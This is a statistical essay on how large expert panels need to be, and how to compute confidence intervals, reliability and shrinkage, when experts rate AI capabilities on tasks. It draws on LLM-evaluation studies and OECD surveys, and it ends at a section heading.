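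Converting each expert's rating to log-odds before averaging is riskier, because it estimates a different quantity and because an answer of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. Researchers have to replace such answers with less extreme ones, such as 0.99 or 0.999 in place of 1. For the ten experts, the combined estimate is 0.975 if 1 is replaced by 0.99, and 0.995 if it is replaced by 0.999.

A median needs its own interval, which comes from the ranks of the ratings. With ten raters, the second-lowest and second-highest ratings enclose the population's median about 98% of the time. With 36 raters, the 12th and 25th ratings enclose it about 97% of the time. The bootstrap is unreliable for medians in small samples, as Hesterberg shows, because the result depends on the gaps between a few ratings near the middle. Its intervals still usually end at the same ranked ratings or at ones next to them.

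Some studies report the share of experts who say that AI can do a task. The simplest formula for the standard error of that share is √(share × (1 − share)/n), which gives zero when everyone says yes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on tests of language models, argues against intervals that rely on the normal curve when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. It found that the bootstrap also did poorly, and that better-suited standard methods and Bayesian intervals were much more reliable. Wilson's interval, one of those standard methods, runs from 72% to 100% if ten out of ten experts say yes.

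The methods give quite different results for the ten experts with a mean of 0.93:

| What it estimates | Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | t interval | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.04 |
| Mean rating | Bootstrap | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Mean rating | t interval on the log-odds scale | 0.93 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Median rating | Ranks (about 98%) | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Share of experts above 0.5 | Wilson | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.98 |

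The t interval is fine for most items in a panel of 36. The log-odds version is safer for averages above about 0.9 or below 0.1, or for panels of ten or fewer. The share of experts who rate a task above 0.5 carries less information than the mean rating, because it treats 0.51 and 0.99 as the same answer. If 24 of 36 experts rate a task above 0.5, Wilson's interval for the share runs from 50% to 80%, which is 1.5 times as wide as the interval for a mean rating.

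### From one item to fifty

Most studies also report an average over all their tasks. With 36 experts and 50 items, this average is less precise than it would be if the 1,800 ratings were independent. The standard deviation of all the ratings is about 0.335, so treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.335/√1,800, or 0.008, and a confidence interval with a half-width below 0.02.

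That calculation is wrong because the ratings aren't independent. An expert who is 0.2 too severe is too severe 50 times over. The table contains 1,800 remainders but only 36 severities, so the variance of the overall average is

0.03/36 + 0.06/(36 × 50) = 0.00087.

The standard error is the square root of the average's variance, 0.029, and the half-width of the confidence interval is 0.06. An interval calculated as if the 1,800 ratings were independent would be less than a third as wide and would contain the expert population's average only about 40% of the time.

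Adding items barely helps, because they shrink only the second term, which is already tiny:

| Items rated by the same 36 experts | Standard error of the overall average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.029 |
| 500 | 0.029 |

This way of calculating error comes from generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational measurement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory is used to assess how far a score generalises to other conditions the researcher would find equally acceptable, such as other raters. Researchers estimate the variance components in an initial study. For any planned design, they then divide each component by the number of separate draws of it that go into the average. A design is crossed if every rater rates every item, and nested if each item has its own raters. A nested design with 36 new experts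 for each of the 50 items would need 1,800 experts. The average would then include 1,800 severities instead of 36, and the standard error would fall to 0.007.

The calculation also depends on whether the 50 items are the only ones of interest. If they are a sample from a longer list of tasks, a different sample would have been easier or harder. This variation adds 0.0225/50 to the variance and raises the standard error to 0.036. Using more items does reduce this part of the variance.

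*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same problem in studies that use language models as raters. In two applications, on safety and on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of model and prompt. In simulations, the usual intervals became less trustworthy as the number of items grew, because they kept narrowing while the error from the choice of raters stayed the same.

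The simplest correct method is to average each expert's 50 ratings and apply the four steps for a single item to the 36 resulting averages. In the running example, their standard deviation is √(0.03 + 0.06/50) = 0.177, so the standard error is again 0.177/√36 = 0.029. The researcher doesn't need to estimate any variance components.

A bootstrap must also draw whole raters, each with all 50 ratings. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this for any group of linked observations. Clustered standard errors instead account for the links with a formula. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which adds the products of the deviations of every pair of observations in the same cluster to the ordinary variance. If the clusters are raters, a severe rater's deviations are mostly negative, so their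 products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) clusters by participant in its analysis of over 60,000 workers' ratings of AI output.

Each rater must also be a separate source of opinion. Asking one language model the same question 36 times produces 36 ratings from one rater, and the repeats may not even be new ratings. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), language models scored each answer three times, but 99.8% of the repeats were at first byte-identical because the service was returning stored replies.

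If the items are also a sample, the bootstrap should resample both raters and items. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analyses a method that draws raters and items separately and keeps the drawn raters' ratings of the drawn items. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), if a participant is drawn twice and an item three times, that participant's rating of that item counts six times.

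No bootstrap is exactly right for crossed data, as Peter McCullagh proved in 2000, but this one only slightly overestimates the standard error. By Owen's formula, it gives 0.038 for the running example, when the correct value is 0.036. It works even when many ratings are missing, and *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to data with more than two factors. Drawing single ratings is far less accurate. Owen calculates that in a data set of 100 million Netflix film ratings, the average rating shares its film with about 56,200 ratings, so a bootstrap of single ratings would understate the variance due to films by roughly that factor.

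### Comparing two items

Separate intervals can understate how precisely the difference between two items' averages is estimated. If the same 36 experts rate both items, each expert's severity cancels and only the remainders contribute, so the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.06/36 and its standard error is 0.058. If each item has its own 36 experts, severity also contributes, so the variance is 2 × 0.09/36 and the standard error is 0.071.

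To compare two items, researchers can subtract each expert's rating of one from the same expert's rating of the other and compute a confidence interval from the 36 differences, as they would from ordinary ratings. This interval can exclude zero even when the items' own intervals overlap so much that many readers would conclude that the panel can't separate them. Suppose that the items average 0.55 and 0.67, with intervals of 0.45 to 0.65 and 0.57 to 0.77. The difference is 0.12 with a half-width of 0.117, so its interval just excludes zero.

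Generalisability theory calls the error in comparisons between items relative error, and the error in an item's own level absolute error. These correspond to consistency and agreement, respectively.

Comparisons between groups of items can be much more precise. If 25 of the tasks are legal and 25 are in design, the difference between the two group averages has a variance of 2 × 0.06/(36 × 25) and a standard error of only 0.012. Adding tasks can shrink this error toward zero only if an expert's views on different legal tasks are unrelated, and some experts surely think that AI is bad at law in general. If 0.005 of the 0.06 reflects such views about each whole group, the standard error rises to 0.020, and adding tasks cannot bring it below 0.017.

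Anand found this limit in benchmarks where language models judge the answers of AI systems. Judges differ in which systems they favour, and adding test questions can't average that out. On MT-Bench, a well-known benchmark, a single judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8 with any number of questions. With one judge and 30 questions, the smallest detectable differences on four sets of questions ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28. These limits apply to scoring answers one at a time. When judges compared two systems' answers directly, the differences in favouritism nearly disappeared, although being shown first raised a system's win rate by 8.6 percentage points.

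### The highest and lowest items

The highest and lowest averages in a long list of tasks are the least trustworthy, and they are the ones readers look at. If experts in general saw no difference between the 50 tasks, the averages from a panel of 36 experts would still differ by chance, and the highest and lowest would typically be about 0.18 apart. A commentator could easily mistake that gap for a real difference in AI's abilities and try to explain it.

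Real differences between the tasks reduce this problem but don't remove it. The task at the top of the list is usually there both because its true average is high and because its error is positive. If the true averages follow a normal curve, the highest of the 50 panel averages in the running example will be around 0.90, while that task's true average will be around 0.88. With ten experts the gap is larger, with a panel average of around 0.93 and a true average of around 0.85.

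An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for choosing an item because of its ratings, since it assumes that the researcher chose the item before seeing them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) used a sensible partial safeguard. Its raters scored each image from 0 to 100 on how AI-generated it looked, and an image counted as AI-looking only if the lower end of its 95% interval was above 60. This rule makes it unlikely that any one image passes by chance, but a few in a large set still may, and the averages of those that pass remain somewhat too high.

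Comparing every item with every other increases the risk of false positives. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, so about 61 pairs would show statistically significant differences at the 5% level even if all the true averages were equal. Standard corrections require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, and *evalci* applies them to all the comparisons between models, including those that a researcher might prefer not to report.

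For the averages themselves, the remedy is shrinkage, which moves each one towards the overall mean:

shrunken average = overall mean + w × (panel average − overall mean).

The weight w is the reliability of the average. When all the experts rate all the items, w is the consistency reliability, 0.93, and an item at 0.85 moves to 0.83. If each item had its own pair of experts, w would be 0.33 and the same item would move to 0.65.

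Shrinkage works because most tasks have true averages near the middle. An observed average of 0.85 is more likely to be a true 0.80 raised by chance than a true 0.90 lowered by chance, because more tasks have true averages near 0.80. In the example with ten experts, w is 0.79, and shrinkage moves the top average from 0.93 to 0.85, the expected value of that task's true average.

When every item has the same number of raters, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. It matters more when the numbers vary, because items with only two or three raters will otherwise tend to fill both ends of the list. Shrinkage attributes part of any extreme average to chance, so if AI really is far better at one task than at the other 49, the shrunken figure will understate the difference. Researchers who know beforehand that tasks fall into distinct groups should therefore shrink each task's average towards its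 group's mean.

### What the interval covers

Every interval so far is for the average opinion of the population of experts that the panel represents. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences and calculated bootstrap intervals for their forecasts. Those who attended the conference on human-level AI expected faster progress on every question. A different mix of conferences would have changed the combined forecast, and the intervals don't include that uncertainty. In the 2017 study by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74 years.

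The interval is also reliable only if the experts who answered resemble those who didn't. Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted for the 2024 paper took part. The researchers looked for signs of bias and found none that would affect the results much, but a standard error doesn't measure such bias, however many people reply.

If only 100 people in the world are qualified to judge a task and 36 of them are on the panel, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8. If the panel is the whole population, there is no sampling error. Messing notes that this can be the case for language models, where a researcher may care only about the particular models chosen. An interval that allows for other models is then wider than necessary.

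The confidence interval around an average forecast is separate from the experts' own uncertainty and from their disagreement. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the median expert gives a 20% chance that AI will be able to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts also disagree, with the middle half putting the chance for 2048 anywhere between 1% and 60%. A larger panel would reliably narrow the interval around the average, but not either of these ranges. In their 2024 paper, Grace and colleagues warned that the band around the forecast was thinner than the year before because the sample was larger, not because opinions had converged.

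A narrow confidence interval around a panel average can still exclude the correct probability. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part in that round. If all of them answered and their answers were spread fairly evenly, the interval for the median would be roughly 54% to 66%. That is a precise estimate of what such experts believed in the late summer of 2025, but it would have been just as narrow if the correct probability had been 5% or 95%.

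The correct answer to a question about whether AI can do something today is 1 if it can and 0 if it can't. The interval from 0.52 to 0.72 contains neither value, and adding more experts would only narrow it around a number between 0 and 1.

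## How many raters are needed

Before a study starts, its designers can solve the confidence-interval formula for the number of experts needed to reach a given precision. That number depends heavily on how they will use the average. In the running example, 11 experts are enough to rank the 50 tasks fairly reliably, but estimating one task's average to within 0.05 takes 139.

### From half-width to number of raters

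If n raters give ratings with a standard deviation of s, the half-width h of the 95% interval is about 1.96·s/√n. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96·s/h)².

If the experts' estimates have a standard deviation of s = 0.30 and the target margin is ±0.10, the required number of raters is (1.96 × 0.30 / 0.10)² ≈ 34.6, which rounds up to 35.

| Standard deviation of ratings | ±0.10 | ±0.05 | ±0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
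| 0.20 | 16 | 62 | 171 |
| 0.30 | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 0.40 | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 0.50 (the most possible) | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |

Halving the width takes four times as many raters, because h is squared. If the experts disagree twice as much, that also takes four times as many raters. A precise average is therefore still possible when experts disagree widely, but it takes many more raters. The bottom row is for researchers who don't know how much their experts will disagree. Its last number is similar to the sample size of opinion polls, which often survey about 1,000 people and report a margin of three points.

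The same formula works for an average over many tasks if s is the standard deviation of the experts' individual averages. In the running example, s is 0.177, so 48 experts who each rate all 50 tasks would estimate the overall average to within 0.05.

The simple formula needs two corrections. First, the multiplier should be the t value instead of 1.96, which adds two or three raters to each number in the ±0.10 column. This correction matters more for small panels. With s = 0.30, the simple formula gives nine raters for ±0.20, but the panel needs 12. The second correction lowers the number of raters needed when qualified experts are scarce. With the same s, if only 100 people could judge the task, ±0.05 would require 59 of them instead of 139.

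Nobody knows s before the study, and a small pilot estimates it poorly. If ten pilot raters give one item ratings with a standard deviation of 0.30, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to the maximum of 0.50, and the number of raters needed for a precision of ±0.10 anywhere from 17 to 97. Having the pilot raters judge several items helps, but the estimate of how much experts differ in severity still comes from only ten people.

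In Charles Stein's 1945 solution, the researcher uses the pilot's t value in the formula. For ten raters that value is 2.26, which gives a total of 47 raters, including the first ten. The final interval keeps the pilot's standard deviation and t value, regardless of the later ratings. If the ratings roughly follow a normal curve, the interval has the planned width and covers the population's average 95% of the time.

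### Ordering the items

A study that only wants to rank its items can set a target reliability instead of a half-width. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for the number of raters gives

k = [R / (1 − R)] · [(1 − r1) / r1],

where R is the reliability the average should reach. For a single-rater reliability of 0.20 and a target of 0.80, k is 4 × 4 = 16.

| Single-rater reliability (r1) | Target 0.70 | Target 0.80 | Target 0.90 |
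|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 76 | 171 |
| 0.10 | 21 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 6 | 14 |

If the true averages and the errors are normally distributed, a panel with a reliability of 0.80 orders two randomly chosen items correctly about 85% of the time, and a panel with a reliability of 0.90 does so about 90% of the time.

When every expert rates every task, differences in severity don't affect the order of the tasks, and r1 in the running example rises to 0.27. Eleven experts are then enough for a reliability of 0.80. The interval around each task's average would still be about ±0.20, which is too wide to show whether experts put the chance at 50% or 65%.

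Averaging just a few raters can make ratings much more reliable. In *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), 921 people rated how strongly properties such as pleasantness apply to a word like "knife", either alone or in a sentence. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.24 to 0.40, depending on the condition, while averages of eight people's ratings reached 0.72 to 0.84.

Ranking tasks doesn't always take fewer experts than estimating their averages, because the number needed for a ranking depends on how much the tasks differ. If the true averages of the 50 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.30, three experts would rank them with a reliability of 0.80. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the same reliability would take 96 experts, far more than the 35 needed to estimate each average to within 0.10.

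Planning from a pilot is risky here too. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender used a pilot to decide on 12 raters per drawing in PainterBench. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.80, which implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.25. If a pilot had estimated single-rater reliability at 0.40, the formula would have given six raters, and their averages would have had a reliability of only 0.67.

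### Deciding whether an item is above a threshold

Many reports don't need the exact average, only whether it is above some cut-off such as 0.5. What matters then is the distance d between the true average and the cut-off. It is tempting to put d into the first formula as the half-width, but that gives the study only an even chance of success. If the true average is 0.60 and the half-width is 0.10, the interval excludes 0.5 only when the panel happens to land above 0.60, which it does half the time. For an 80% chance, the formula becomes

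n = ((1.96 + 0.84)·s/d)².

With s = 0.30, a task needs 18 raters if its true average is 0.20 from the cut-off, 71 if it is 0.10 away, and 283 if it is 0.05 away.

In the running example, about a quarter of the tasks have true averages within 0.05 of 0.5. No affordable panel is large enough to determine which side of 0.5 these averages are on. It would be sensible to put these tasks in a third category, "too close to call", instead of sorting them by the panel's average.

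### More items or more raters per item

A team that can collect 1,800 ratings can estimate a separate probability for each of 50 tasks to within about ±0.10, or for each of 12 tasks to within ±0.05.

A study that estimates the average over a long list of tasks, such as everything lawyers do, should spread its ratings over more tasks. When 36 experts all rate the same 50 tasks, the standard error for the whole list is 0.036. If each expert rates 50 different tasks, so that 1,800 tasks get one rating each, it falls to 0.030. Most of the remaining error comes from differences in the experts' severity, so recruiting more experts and asking each for fewer ratings reduces it further. With 180 experts rating ten tasks each, the standard error is 0.015.

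This assumes that adding a task takes no extra work. If writing and checking a task description takes as much work as nine ratings, and each task has its own raters, the best number of raters per task is √(rater variance / item variance × 9). In the running example, this is √(4 × 9) = 6.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports spreading ratings across more documents when the goal is to rank whole AI systems by the ratings of their output. Collecting one rating on each of n documents gave consistently more stable rankings than collecting two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

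A group from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology is often on the other side of this question. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, a paper that appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, simulated how best to spend a rating budget when the aim is to tell which of two AI models better matches human judgement. Their simulator works in four steps:

1. It draws, for each item, a probability for every possible answer. The probabilities follow patterns in real datasets, in which people labelled comments as toxic, for example, or chatbot conversations as unsafe.
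2. It draws human answers and the answers of model A from those same probabilities, so A is as good a match as possible.
3. It mixes random noise into the probabilities and draws model B's answers from the result, so B is worse by construction.
4. It checks whether a significance test detects that A is better.

They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination, with total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and from one to 500 raters per item.

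The best split between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended mostly on the measure used to compare the models. Accuracy compares only the most common answer for each item. On a dataset of offensive language rated by people from 21 countries, it needed 2,500 ratings and worked best with two raters per item. Total variation compares the full distribution of answers. On the same dataset, it needed only 1,000 ratings, and the test gave its strongest result with about seven items and 140 raters per item. On every dataset, at least one measure needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total.

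Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's own account of the work, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. Treating this number as a rule for expert panels would be a mistake, because it comes from a significance test between two models, and the confidence intervals give a different result. For total variation on the offensive-language data, the narrowest interval came with seven raters per item, not 140.

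Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated answers on a numerical scale in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, so their study is closer to the case of probability ratings. They found that five to ten answers per item were too few for many common measures, and that up to 100 per item could make better use of a fixed budget. One of their main measures compares a model's average answer with the human average item by item, so noise in each item's average distorts the result. That noise largely cancels when a study averages over all of a system's documents, which may be why the study of stable rankings led to the opposite advice.

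These simulations also treat every rating as coming from a new person, so they ignore that some raters are consistently harsher than others. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by resampling whole raters from real data. In one dataset, 123 people all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it took this into account. In another dataset, each group of raters judged its own batch of 20 comments. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 for four of the eight measures, so a number calculated for independent ratings can be several times too small.

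### Letting each expert see only some of the items

Few experts will rate hundreds of tasks, so large studies usually give each person a subset, which is called an incomplete design. In the running example, 72 experts could each rate 25 of the 50 tasks, which again gives 36 ratings per task and 1,800 in total. Each task's standard error stays at 0.05, and the standard error of the average over these 50 tasks falls from 0.029 to 0.021 because there are twice as many experts. The standard error of the difference between two tasks rises slightly, from 0.058 to about 0.065, because the two averages no longer come from exactly the same experts. A statistical model that estimates each expert's severity can remove most of that increase.

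The model only works if the subsets overlap. If one group rates only legal tasks and another only design tasks, nobody can tell whether the legal tasks are harder or the first group is more severe. Random assignment usually creates enough overlap. PainterBench had each person rate one batch of 30 drawings, then rescaled each person's ratings to a common mean and spread. This removes differences in severity if the batches are equally good on average. Rescaling would be a bad choice for probabilities because it also removes the overall level of the ratings, so a panel that thinks AI can do nearly everything would look the same as one that thinks it can do hardly anything.

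The OECD considered an incomplete design for its surveys of computer scientists, in which each expert would rate only some of the questions, but rejected it. According to Baret and colleagues, the design would need a large sample to estimate the missing ratings reliably, and the project couldn't sort questions by specialty because many require expertise in both language and vision. The first point is fair for a small panel, because 33 experts who each answered half the questions would give only 16 or 17 ratings per question. But a shorter survey might also have attracted more experts. The second point is an objection to matching questions with specialists, which random assignment doesn't require.

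### Adding raters to contested items

A team can also save money by starting with a few raters per task and adding more where they are most useful. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 0.20 on 25 tasks and 0.40 on the other 25. A precision of ±0.10 requires 16 raters for each task in the first group and 62 for each task in the second, or 1,950 ratings in total. Using 62 raters for every task would take 3,100 ratings. If the goal is to sort tasks by a cut-off, the extra raters should go to tasks near it, except those so close that no realistic number of raters could show which side they are on.

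The danger lies in the rule for when to stop adding ratings. The study of work with AI agents by Shao and colleagues illustrates this, even though its design looks careful. Its 52 experts rated tasks on a five-point scale. Each task received at least two ratings, with extra reviews to keep the standard deviation at 1 or less. A task with two ratings therefore passes if the scores are at most one point apart.

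Suppose that half of all experts would score a task 2 and the other half would score it 4, so the true average is 3. Half the time, the first two experts give the same score. The review then stops with a standard deviation of zero and an average of 2 or 4, which is one point off. If the first two disagree, a third expert can't bring the standard deviation down to 1, and a fourth can do so only by making the split three to one. The review therefore stops only when the panel happens to understate the disagreement among experts.

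An interval calculated from such ratings is too narrow, because the researchers selected for a small spread. The reported alpha of 0.539 is probably too high for the same reason. Collecting more opinions on contested tasks was a good idea, but the team should have fixed the number of extra raters in advance, or used Stein's method, and accepted whatever disagreement remained. The study's main result sorts tasks into four zones according to whether AI's capability and workers' desire for automation are high or low. With so few experts per task, a different pair could easily move a task near a boundary into another zone.

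Selecting tasks for agreement can greatly raise a reliability figure, as an appendix to the study shows. Differences between tasks made up only 5% of the variance in workers' ratings of how much they wanted AI to take a task over, after adjusting for the workers' backgrounds and attitudes. At that level, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 76 workers per task. The team then kept 238 tasks on which workers disagreed relatively little and whose average ratings were far from the overall mean, and that share rose to 40.5%. Both criteria raise the share almost by definition, so the increase is weak evidence about how reliable workers' ratings are.

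### The OECD's test of small and large panels

The OECD tried to find out whether a larger panel is worth the effort. It contacted 189 computer scientists about rating AI on science questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. Sixty-three answered and 33 finished the survey. Baret and colleagues report that 15 of the 19 graduate students contacted finished it, which means only 18 of the 170 more experienced experts did. More than half of those offered an €800 fee finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship.

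OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) compares these 33 with 12 "core experts" who had worked with the project before. The figures are each group's average confidence that AI could answer the questions:

| Difficulty of question | 12 core experts | 33 new experts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 73% |
| Medium | 62% | 53% |
| Hard | 56% | 45% |

The volume concludes that "More experts do not add value to the results", partly because the two groups' ratings had similar averages and spreads. But a larger panel reduces the standard error of the average, not the spread of opinion, and the volume doesn't compare the groups' standard errors.

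In the literacy and science studies, the experts' individual averages had standard deviations of 14.5 to 17.3 points. If 16 is typical, the 95% confidence interval for the panel's average is roughly ±10 points with 12 experts and ±6 with 33. The larger panel's average was therefore considerably more precise, whether or not it differed from the smaller panel's. A margin of ±5 points would require about 40 experts.

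The results also don't establish whether the two groups differ on average. The new experts were less confident at every level, by 5, 9 and 11 points. But the interval for a difference between the groups has a half-width of about 11 points, so the true gap on the hard questions could be anywhere from roughly zero to 22 points.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of panel size, because the groups differed in other ways. The core experts saw the questions in advance and met to discuss the results, while the new ones worked alone and included many students. A better test would draw random panels of 12 from the 33 and measure how much their averages vary. With a standard deviation of 16, the average of such a panel would typically differ from the average of all 33 by 3.7 points.

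The OECD's decision to go back to small groups may still have been right. Recruiting was slow and costly, and a precision of ±10 points is enough to show that experts expected AI to do much better on easy questions than on hard ones. The volume also cites a check against GPT-3.5's actual answers, but that concerns accuracy rather than precision. The volume's evidence supports the claim that more experts weren't worth the money for this purpose, but not the much stronger claim that they add nothing.

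### The advice to use six to twelve experts

Guides to expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgement for decisions, recommend panels far smaller than most of the numbers above. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* reports that a panel of practitioners advised including at least six experts and felt that the benefit of adding more starts to drop off after 12, though it says there is no absolute guideline. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* found recommendations of at least four, three to five, and six to 12, and chose a target of eight. Rowe and Wright (2001) suggest five to 20 for the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Understanding current UK practice for the incidental identification of vertebral fragility fractures* notes that published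 studies have used three experts or fewer.

With the running example's standard deviation of 0.30, panels of these sizes give the following intervals for a single item:

| Raters | Half-width |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.75 |
| 4 | ±0.48 |
| 6 | ±0.31 |
| 8 | ±0.25 |
| 12 | ±0.19 |
| 20 | ±0.14 |
| 36 | ±0.10 |

Each additional expert improves precision less than the one before, as the practitioners say, but this is true at every panel size, and 12 is not a threshold. Going from 12 experts to 24 still cuts the half-width by about a third, to ±0.13. With fewer than six experts, the interval for one item is so wide that the panel average is almost useless for predicting what other experts would think.

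The advice to use six to 12 experts is a poor fit for a study that publishes a separate probability for every task, but that number can be plenty for other purposes. Twelve experts who rate all 50 tasks would rank them with a reliability of 0.82 and estimate the overall average to within about 0.11. Elicitation studies also tend to involve long interviews about a few quantities, where the experts' reasons may matter as much as their numbers, and a handful of well-chosen specialists may cover most of the arguments.

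A better argument for stopping at 12 experts is that the next 12 may have read the same papers and make the same mistakes. Sample-size formulas assume that experts' errors are independent, so they may overstate how much the extra experts would improve the average.

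## Errors that the raters share

Averaging cannot cancel an error that every expert makes. If all 36 experts have read the same overoptimistic paper, their average will be precise but too high, and so would the average of 1,000 experts who had read it.

### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Suppose expert raters estimate how often an AI system would succeed at each of many tasks, so that both the estimate and the truth are numbers between 0 and 1. A rater's error is the estimate minus the truth. Let σ² be the mean of one rater's squared errors, which includes any constant bias. The error correlation, c, is 0 if two raters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error.

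1. The average's error is the sum of the n raters' errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n².
2. The variance of the sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of cσ², one for each ordered pair of raters.
3. Dividing nσ² + n(n − 1)cσ² by n² gives

variance of the average's error = σ²[c + (1 − c)/n].

More raters shrink the second term but leave the first as it is. If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n, so a panel with correlated errors is only as accurate as a smaller panel of independent raters. The size of that smaller panel is the effective number of raters:

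effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

If the correlation c between any two raters' errors is 0.3, the average of 36 raters is as precise as the average of 36/(1 + 35c), or about 3.1, independent raters. Doubling the panel to 72 raises this number to about 3.2, and no panel can exceed 1/c, or about 3.3.

| Error correlation (c) | 6 raters | 12 raters | 36 raters | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
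| 0.05 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler derived this limit in 1985 for forecasts from dependent sources. Robin Hogarth had concluded from a related model in 1978 that eight to 12 experts usually come close to the best that a panel can do. The table supports that advice if c is 0.3, because 12 experts already provide most of the possible accuracy, but a larger panel would be considerably more accurate if c is 0.05.

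Recruiting experts who make different mistakes can help much more than recruiting more experts of the same kind. If the 36 raters came from two fields of 18, with an error correlation of 0.3 within each field and none between them, their average would be as precise as that of 5.9 independent raters instead of 3.1.

The error correlation, c, is easy to confuse with single-rater reliability, r1. Researchers can calculate r1 from the ratings alone, but they need the true answers to calculate c. If two experts rank tasks in the same order, r1 is high whether they are both right or both making the same mistakes. Studies of AI capability seldom have enough true answers to estimate c, so the value of 0.3 is an illustration. For yes-or-no outcomes, c also includes the effect of chance: if well-informed experts all give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, they are all off by 0.6.

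### Why the spread cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose the shared errors in the running example are typically 0.10 in size, upwards on some tasks and downwards on others. A shared error shifts every expert's rating of a task by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between their ratings. The standard deviation of the ratings depends only on those differences, so it is still 0.30, and the standard error calculated from it is also unchanged. The average's total error is √(shared error² + standard error²).

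| Raters | Standard error | Total error | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.087 | 0.132 | 82% |
| 36 | 0.050 | 0.112 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.100 | 15% |

Increasing the number of experts from 36 to 1,000 cuts the standard error by four-fifths but the total error by only a tenth. It also makes the confidence interval much more misleading for anyone who reads it as the range likely to contain the true value.

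### What disagreement does for accuracy

For any set of ratings and any true value, an exact identity links the error of the average to the spread:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the individuals − spread.

Here the spread is the mean squared deviation of the ratings from their average, with a divisor of n instead of n − 1. The identity holds because each rater's error is the rating's deviation from the average plus the average's own error. Squaring this sum and averaging over the raters gives the spread, plus the average's squared error, plus a cross term, which is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero.

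If three raters give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the true value is 0.9, their squared errors are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.22. The ratings average 0.5, and their spread, measured as the mean squared distance from that average, is 0.18/3 = 0.06. The squared error of the average is 0.16, which equals the mean squared error minus the spread (0.22 − 0.06).

The identity implies that the squared error of the average is never larger than the mean squared error of the individual estimates, and is smaller whenever the experts disagree. This holds even if the experts share a large error. The average is therefore a better choice than the estimate of one expert picked at random.

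The average can still be less accurate than most of the individual estimates. If two experts correctly answer 0.9 and a third answers 0, the average is 0.6, which is less accurate than two of the three answers. Murphy and colleagues describe the wisdom of crowds as the tendency of a combined forecast to beat a large majority of the individual ones. That is a stronger claim than the identity supports, and they note that the usual argument for it assumes independent and unbiased judgements.

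More disagreement does not by itself make an average more accurate, even though the formula subtracts the spread. If the three experts had answered 0, 0.5 and 1, the average would still be 0.5 and its squared error 0.16, because the average squared error of the individual answers would have risen by as much as the spread. Disagreement helps if it comes from experts who know different things, since their average then draws on more information. Grace and colleagues note that the widely differing answers in their own survey of AI researchers mean that few respondents can be close to the truth, while the average may or may not be.

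### Evidence that everyone has seen

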